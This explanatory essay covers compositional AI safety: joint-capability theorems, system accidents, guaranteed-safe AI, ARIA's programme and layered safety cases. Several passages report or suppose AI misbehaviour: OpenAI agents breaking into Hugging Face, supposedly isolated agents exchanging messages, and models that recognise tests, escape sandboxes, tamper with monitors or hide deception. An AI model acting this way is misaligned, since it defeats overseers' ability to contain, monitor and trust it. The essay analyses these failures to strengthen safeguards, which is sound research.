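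To find out how common joint conditions are, Spera examined 900 tool-use traces from two public collections. Each trace records the steps of a task that needs several tools. He found at least one joint condition in 42.6% of the traces, with 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. A program identified the joint conditions in the first collection. Two people labelled a tenth of those traces by hand and largely agreed with each other, but Spera acknowledges that the program may still have counted too many or too few. He planned to repeat the study on two more collections but had no results yet.

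The 42.6% figure suggests that a model of agents should include rules with joint conditions, but it doesn't measure how often two safe agents combine into an unsafe pair. Most joint conditions are as ordinary as needing both a date and a city to book a hotel.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Spera's theorem shows that components that cannot reach anything forbidden on their own can do so when combined. His conclusion is broader than the theorem supports. He says that checking components individually and then combining them gives engineers no formal guarantee about the whole, however careful the design. But engineers also check restrictiveness one component at a time, and combining restrictive components always produces a restrictive system.

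A similar remedy works for capabilities. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. An engineer can therefore choose one safe set in advance and give each agent only capabilities from that set. However many agents join, their combined capabilities are still a subset of it, so the team is safe. In the smallest example, the set can include u₁ or u₂ but not both. This excludes one agent that would be harmless on its own, just as restrictiveness excludes system B.

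If all the rules are known, checking a specific team is also fast. The program gives every rule a counter for its unmet conditions. Whenever the team gains a capability, the program lowers the counter of each rule that needs it, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k conditions each, the work is roughly proportional to

n + m · k

Checking 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four conditions each takes about 21,000 small steps, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Adding a rule later requires only another check of the same kind.

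Listing every dangerous combination in advance can take far longer. Suppose a forbidden action needs 20 things, and each has its own pair of tools, either of which can supply it. Then there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose just enough tools for the action. Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a combination is minimal, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe if any one member is removed. This appears to be a mistake, because his own fast check can settle the question if we run it once on the whole combination and once more with each member left out. For a combination of ten capabilities, that takes 11 checks.

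Knowing all the rules is much harder than applying them. A travel company can list what its booking software does, but an agent built on a language model can write new programs and so gain capabilities that nobody listed. Spera suggests learning rules from records of past behaviour, but leaves open how many records that would take. A dangerous combination that no agent has yet tried would not appear in those records. The fast check would then correctly find that the listed rules lead to nothing forbidden, even though the real system could still reach a forbidden outcome.

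### Understood parts and aligned agents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that interpretability doesn't compose either. He understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it. He understands all these pieces and how they connect, but not what happens inside a trained network.

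He applies the same reasoning to the idea of keeping AI safe by building only tools that have no aims of their own. Transistors and wires are tools in this sense, but if people can build an AI agent that pursues goals, they will build it from transistors and wires. A system made entirely of tools is therefore not necessarily a tool.

His view of alignment is more mixed. If every agent in a large organisation of AIs wants what its human overseers want and accepts their corrections, he thinks the organisation will probably behave well too, provided the agents are capable enough to predict how their actions will affect the whole and choose accordingly. Less capable agents can't do this. People in big organisations rarely see how their actions affect the whole, so a company of well-meaning employees can still do things that none of them wants.

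This is a problem for factored cognition, which gives each small question to a separate person or model. Wentworth points out that he could watch any single logic gate in a computer and confirm that it did nothing suspicious, but checking every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program. He raises the same objection to hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. As the pieces get smaller and more numerous, more of the difficulty lies in combining the results.

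Readers of his essay disagreed about how much follows from this. One replied that supporters of factored cognition already accept that understood pieces don't necessarily make an understandable whole. They claim only that engineers can choose to combine pieces so that the whole is understandable, as they have with chip factories and the tens of millions of lines of code in the Linux kernel. This reader thought the bigger risk was that opaque systems of equal power might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that anyone understands chip factories or the Linux kernel well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

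In a further exchange, one reader suggested that a fairly large network of aligned components could stay aligned if the components interacted only in simple, predictable ways. The reader added that people optimistic about factored cognition probably regard ordinary language as a good enough way to connect the components. Wentworth was surprised that anyone would think so. In his experience, people usually agree on what words like "tree" mean, but a client often can't explain to a seller what they want.

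The transistor example shows that understanding the parts isn't enough, which few people dispute. It is weaker evidence against studying circuits, because the learned weights are most of what makes a trained network hard to understand, and a description of transistors and training code leaves them out. Gross and colleagues built a proof about a small transformer from facts about its circuits, although their trouble with unexplained noise supports Wentworth.

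### Accidents in which nothing failed

Engineers have faced this problem in physical systems for much longer. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson proposes an approach to safety based on systems theory. She argues that "Safety is a system property, not a component property", and that engineers therefore have to control it at the system level.

*Engineering a Safer World* uses the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars, as one of its main examples. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals. This was normal, and the engineers expected it. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a sign that the craft had landed, which is what its engineers had been told such signals meant, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have helped. The book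 calls this a *component interaction accident*, as opposed to a *component failure accident*, in which some part breaks.

People's decisions can also be reasonable separately and dangerous in combination. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who normally checked them had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show whether they were closed. The crew had also lowered the bow by filling its ballast tanks, because the loading ramp at Zeebrugge didn't reach the upper deck at high tide. Open doors alone didn't make the disaster inevitable, since a sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its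 doors open. The people who designed the ship, planned the port and set the timetable each made reasonable decisions given what they knew, but didn't see how those decisions affected one another.

A system with unreliable parts can also be safe if it fails into a harmless state. The book therefore concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly. Safety devices add parts to a system, so they can also cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

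Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow about the danger but think he considered only one remedy, adding backup parts. Engineers can also make a system simpler or loosen the links between its parts. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to this kind of design. It divides the sky into sectors that don't interact, and strictly limits how controllers hand an aircraft from one sector to the next. Wide gaps between aircraft also give controllers time to correct a mistake, though they mean fewer aircraft can use the same airspace.

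Engineers can examine some systems part by part, even if safety is a property of the whole system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made the parts nearly independent, so controllers can manage one sector without knowing everything about the others. Language models have no similar separation inside them, since all their layers share the residual stream. Developers have more freedom to separate the parts of a multi-agent system, because they decide which agents can exchange information and in what form.

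### Contracts between components

Contract-based design is one way to try to prevent accidents like the lander's. It applies assume-guarantee reasoning to a whole design, including its hardware, by giving each component a written contract that lists its assumptions and guarantees.

The contract for the lander's software would have included the assumption that the legs send a signal only when they touch the ground. The contract for the legs would have listed the false signals they send while unfolding. Anyone comparing the two would have seen the conflict before launch, and could have changed the software to ignore signals until the legs had finished unfolding. The accident was a system failure, but a contract for each component would have been enough to prevent it, provided that both contracts covered the signals.

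Spera considers contracts one of the closest relatives of his method, but notes two differences. First, a contract check applies to a fixed set of components and a property already stated, whereas his method looks for everything a growing set of capabilities could reach. Second, no component in his example breaks its guarantee.

Contracts can still be useful despite the second difference, because a contract can include an assumption about other components. The contract for the agent with access to customer records could assume that no agent it works with can send email outside the company. An engineer who tried to add the email agent would then find a conflict, even though neither agent had done anything wrong.

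The first difference is more important. Somebody has to foresee that records and email are dangerous together before they can write a contract that keeps them apart. Spera's check can find a combination that nobody foresaw, as long as the individual rules that lead to it are on the list. A developer could run the check to find dangerous combinations and then write contracts to prevent them.

Neither method works if the description omits some of the connections between components. The original theorem about restrictiveness, for instance, covers systems that exchange signals. Brackin and colleagues describe a separate version for systems that share memory or other resources, because a shared resource is awkward to represent as an exchange of signals. An engineer who proves that two programs send each other no messages may overlook a folder that both can write to.

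The AI evaluation organisation METR found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). When isolation fails, agents can combine their capabilities, so tests of each agent alone no longer show what they can do together. Developers therefore need separate evidence that the isolation holds, for example from trying to pass information between two agents through every resource they share.

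## Breaking a safety claim about a whole AI system into sub-claims

Evidence that agents are isolated supports only one part of the claim that the whole system is safe to run. One way to support the full claim is to prove mathematically that the system's effects on the world will be acceptable. Another is to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that gives evidence for each sub-claim, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants.

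### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods for the mathematical route. Each method has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

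Block-by-block verifiers prove statements about a network's outputs, for example that a classifier still outputs "dog" when its input changes slightly. Adding a world model extends the proof to the effects of those outputs. This matters for a chatbot, because whether its text harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do.

One of their examples is a system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. The world model relates a molecule's structure to disease, and the specification limits the acceptable risk. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000, and the world model's estimate for a certain sequence is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The verifier has to use the higher figure, so it rejects the sequence, which may well be harmless. A good world model will often give a range like this, since the evidence may not support a single probability.

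The network that proposes the sequences can remain a black box. If the verifier checks every output before it takes effect, the proof doesn't depend on how the network produced the output. This avoids having to find out what each layer of a transformer passes to the next, but the proof still depends on the world model and the specification being right.

### Building each component from parts

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know the environment well, as they do for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program for experts to audit. Their most ambitious plan starts from the laws of physics and builds successive approximations on them, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Each approximation would need a proof that it is sound.

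Specifications can form a hierarchy too. The bottom level consists of simple devices such as sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a proof that it does its job and reveals any tampering. Larger systems combine these devices, and their proofs rely on the proofs for their parts. The hierarchy has to include hardware because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on.

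The verifier uses assume-guarantee reasoning to divide the main proof into smaller proofs about components. This is difficult because some components have no specification. Nobody can state precisely what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian, although "the car does not hit anybody" is much easier to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods that infer the conditions between components automatically. CoVeNN did something similar when it searched for the ranges at a cut in a network.

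They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended. Some of the levels are:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 5: parts written by AI, all audited by humans | 7: everything humans might want, in every context |
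| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proved limit on the failure rate, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where it is known how much of the system's possible behaviour the verifier has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a proved limit on the probability of failure.

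A high grade on one of the three parts doesn't make up for a low grade on another. At level 2, for example, a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language. Even a flawless proof would then show only that the system satisfies the AI's interpretation of the specification.

### Objections and replies

Harm is hard to define. People disagree about borderline cases, and the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that a chatbot believes is harmful doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm fairly well until a capable system starts to optimise for that measure.

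Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking several specifications at once, or using conditions that are stricter than safety requires. They also recommend starting with easy cases, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need somebody to formalise what the system should do, and that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. These are good replies for login systems, but for a general-purpose chatbot they show only that other approaches face the same problem.

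A second objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then by the formula for chained steps, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, the guaranteed probability is only 37% for 10,000 steps, so a system that runs for a long time needs an extremely accurate model. The developer also needs separate evidence for ε, because the proof doesn't establish it.

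For human behaviour, the world model lists things a person might do, and the verifier checks that the system is safe whichever of them happens. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a longer list means fewer of the system's actions can be proved safe. If the list includes every foolish use of a piece of advice, the verifier may have to reject nearly all advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every output the verifier might approve. The attacker's knowledge of the world may also be stored in a form that no human can audit.

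Even a perfect proof applies only to its world model, not to the world itself. For instance, someone who knew all of physics would still need facts about human cells to tell whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is probably their best argument. Tests can still reveal effects nobody thought to model, and the researchers recommend using both proofs and tests.

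They also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Another option is to approve the system for a limited period and verify it again afterwards, which keeps n small.

### Where the ARIA programme stands

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

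The plan has changed a lot since then. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme therefore moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to developing tools for modelling and proof. ARIA adds on its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that events have falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper does little good if people can run an equally powerful system without one.

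ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme also has a rolling call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate red team then tests each verified system by attacking it.

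The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write proofs for a small, trusted program to check. An agent can search for a proof by any method, because a faulty proof will fail the check. Ammann also wants a common mathematical language for combining different kinds of model, such as a neural controller and a model of the power grid it controls.

Starting with software has good precedent. In an earlier American programme, a formally verified operating-system kernel called seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The specification for such a component is fairly short, and the world model mostly describes what an attacker can do.

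But proving that an AI-written program is correct is a different goal from proving that an AI system's actions are safe, and it does little to answer the objections about harm and human behaviour. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs get larger, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which humans still have to check.

### Dividing the top claim of a safety case

A verified sandbox for AI agents would also be useful in a safety case, where proofs, tests and expert judgement can all count as evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Its writers must state how much risk is acceptable, and the argument applies only to the stated use.

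Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) came after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It relies on three kinds of safeguard, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists as alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case could arrange them under a top claim such as "Training this model will not cause serious harm outside the training system":

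- *Alignment training.* The model rarely attempts anything harmful. The evidence could include tests of its behaviour, along with checks on whether it recognises that it is being tested.
- *Containment.* If the model does attempt something harmful, it can't reach outside systems. The evidence could come from red teams that try to break out of the sandbox.
- *Monitoring.* If the model starts to break out, a monitor detects it and stops the run in time. The evidence could be the share of staged escapes that the monitor catches.

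Each of these claims needs further sub-claims. Containment, for example, works only if the sandbox has no exploitable hole, the network connection is closed, and every service the model can reach is secure. One level up, by contrast, a single working safeguard may be enough to prevent harm.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It also expected the practices to change. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI implemented it fully.

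By November the company was describing safety cases as one of its new processes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. During training, OpenAI can't yet rely fully on the model's alignment, so it depends more on containment and monitoring than at later stages.

### The arithmetic of dependence

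The strength of such an argument depends on how its sub-claims combine. Suppose three sub-claims must all hold, and each is 95% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, so all three hold with probability at least 85%, however they are related. If they are independent, the probability is 0.95³, or about 85.7%. If they are always true or false together, it is 95%.

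Now suppose there are three safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent harm, and each fails 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1/8,000

If they always fail together, the probability is 1/20, which is 400 times as high. A developer who knows only the three separate failure rates can't guarantee a probability lower than 1/20.

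Even a rare common cause of failure makes harm much more likely. If something disables all three safeguards 1% of the time, harm gets through at least 1% of the time, however well they work otherwise. That is 80 times the rate calculated by assuming the safeguards fail independently.

Establishing the lower rate directly also takes far more testing. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 tests without a failure, whereas ruling out a joint failure rate above 1 in 8,000 takes about 24,000 failure-free tests of the complete system. The developer can instead test each safeguard separately and multiply the resulting failure rates, but only with evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

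In a large argument where every sub-claim must hold, small chances of error add up, as they do in a long chain of reasoning steps. For an argument with 100 sub-claims, each would have to be 99.95% likely to guarantee a 95% chance that all of them hold, however they are related. Splitting a claim more finely can make the evidence easier to check, but it also raises the standard each piece of evidence must meet.

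### Why AI safeguards may fail together

Alignment, containment and monitoring can fail from the same causes. A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, which makes both its alignment and the monitor look better than they are. A model that is good at finding security holes may be able to both escape its sandbox and tamper with the monitor.

The probability that all three safeguards fail is the chance that alignment fails, times the chance that containment fails given that alignment has failed, times the chance that monitoring fails given that both of the others have. If these chances are 5%, 40% and 50%, the result is 1%. The 50% applies to cases in which a misaligned model has already got out of its sandbox, and such a model may be unusually good at hiding what it does. Testing the monitor on ordinary mistakes therefore estimates a different probability. The same problem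 arose when one component's success rate was measured on inputs that another component never sends it.

OpenAI says that its layers reduce dependence on any single safeguard, so that others can help if one fails. They do, but having several layers doesn't make their failures independent. Some of OpenAI's other measures help more directly. It runs training without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests show how well containment works against a capable opponent, which is closer to the conditional failure rate that the argument depends on.

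Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. The first limit would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it went far beyond human understanding. A safety case that was sound for one model may therefore fail for a more capable one, even with the same safeguards.

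### Combining the evidence automatically

Developers update AI systems so often that a written safety case can soon be out of date. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes storing each piece of evidence in a form that software can combine. Each record lists a property, how and under what conditions it was measured, and the result. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the dataset or model, so nobody can accidentally apply the result to a different version.

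Rules then calculate what the records imply for the combined system. Zhao illustrates them with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers:

- A collection of 8,000 documents is 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The new figure is the weighted average, 92%.
- The system counts as "truthful" only if its documents are accurate and its search finds the right ones often enough.
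- A test result for the search model counts only if there is also a record that the model's training finished properly.

The records form a graph without loops, so a claim can't support itself. When a developer changes one component, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on that component. Monitoring continues after release. In the illustration, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. This exceeds both the 3% limit, which triggers an alert to an engineer, and the 4% limit, which makes the software restore the previous version.

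This would improve on evidence scattered across separate reports, but the answers depend on the quality of the rules. The 92% figure is right for a document picked at random, but if half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy is 87.5%. The rule for truthfulness has a more serious gap. Accurate documents and a good search are necessary for such a chatbot but not sufficient, because the model can still misstate the documents' contents.

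Dependence between models' errors can also make a group that votes on the answer less reliable than its weakest member. Zhao suggests using the weakest member's robustness score as a conservative estimate for such a group, but this estimate can be too high. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 60% of the time. They might all be right on 40% of the questions, while only one is right on each of the others, with each model right on a third of those. The two wrong models then outvote the right one, so the group is right only 40% of the time.

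Zhao recognises that some judgements can't be expressed as a number, and suggests that a policy could also require a signed expert review. The chatbot demonstrates how the method works but provides no evidence that the method makes deployed systems safer.

### Interpretability as evidence

Zhao lists "the absence of deceptive circuits" among the properties that a record could describe. The chatbot example contains no such record, and its argument doesn't depend on the idea. OpenAI's training guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, don't rely on dividing a model into internal parts either. They propose monitoring for misaligned actions and are meant to keep the model's written reasoning informative.

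*Safety Cases* gives interpretability a much larger role in what it calls an "understanding safety case", in which the developer would analyse the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. This would be a full argument from internal decomposition, but *Safety Cases* says only that progress in interpretability "could eventually enable" it. Existing proofs about whole transformers cover only very small ones.

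Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest use of interpretability, which might let engineers multiply failure rates inside a single model, as they do for independent safeguards. Engineers would first have to find two mechanisms that must both fail before harm occurs, and then show that they fail independently. That would be hard in a transformer, where all components share the residual stream.

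Interpretability could also provide partial evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a test looks for signs of deception in their activations. If the test detects half of the deceptive models and never raises a false alarm, 950 models pass, and 50 of those are deceptive. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 5%. If the test detects 95 of the 100, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

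The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many deceptive models the test would catch, which is hard to measure. Researchers can plant deception in a model and see whether the test finds it, but deception that arises in ordinary training may look different inside the model. If the test uses sparse autoencoders, a failure to find deception is even harder to interpret, because two training runs of the autoencoder on the same model often find different features.

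Even an imperfect test of this kind could be valuable if it fails for different reasons from the other safeguards. A model that recognises a behavioural test can give the right answers, but it may be harder for the model to hide that recognition from someone who examines its activations. To measure how much the test adds, researchers would need to try it on models that have already fooled the behavioural tests, because a detection rate measured on easier cases could be far too high.
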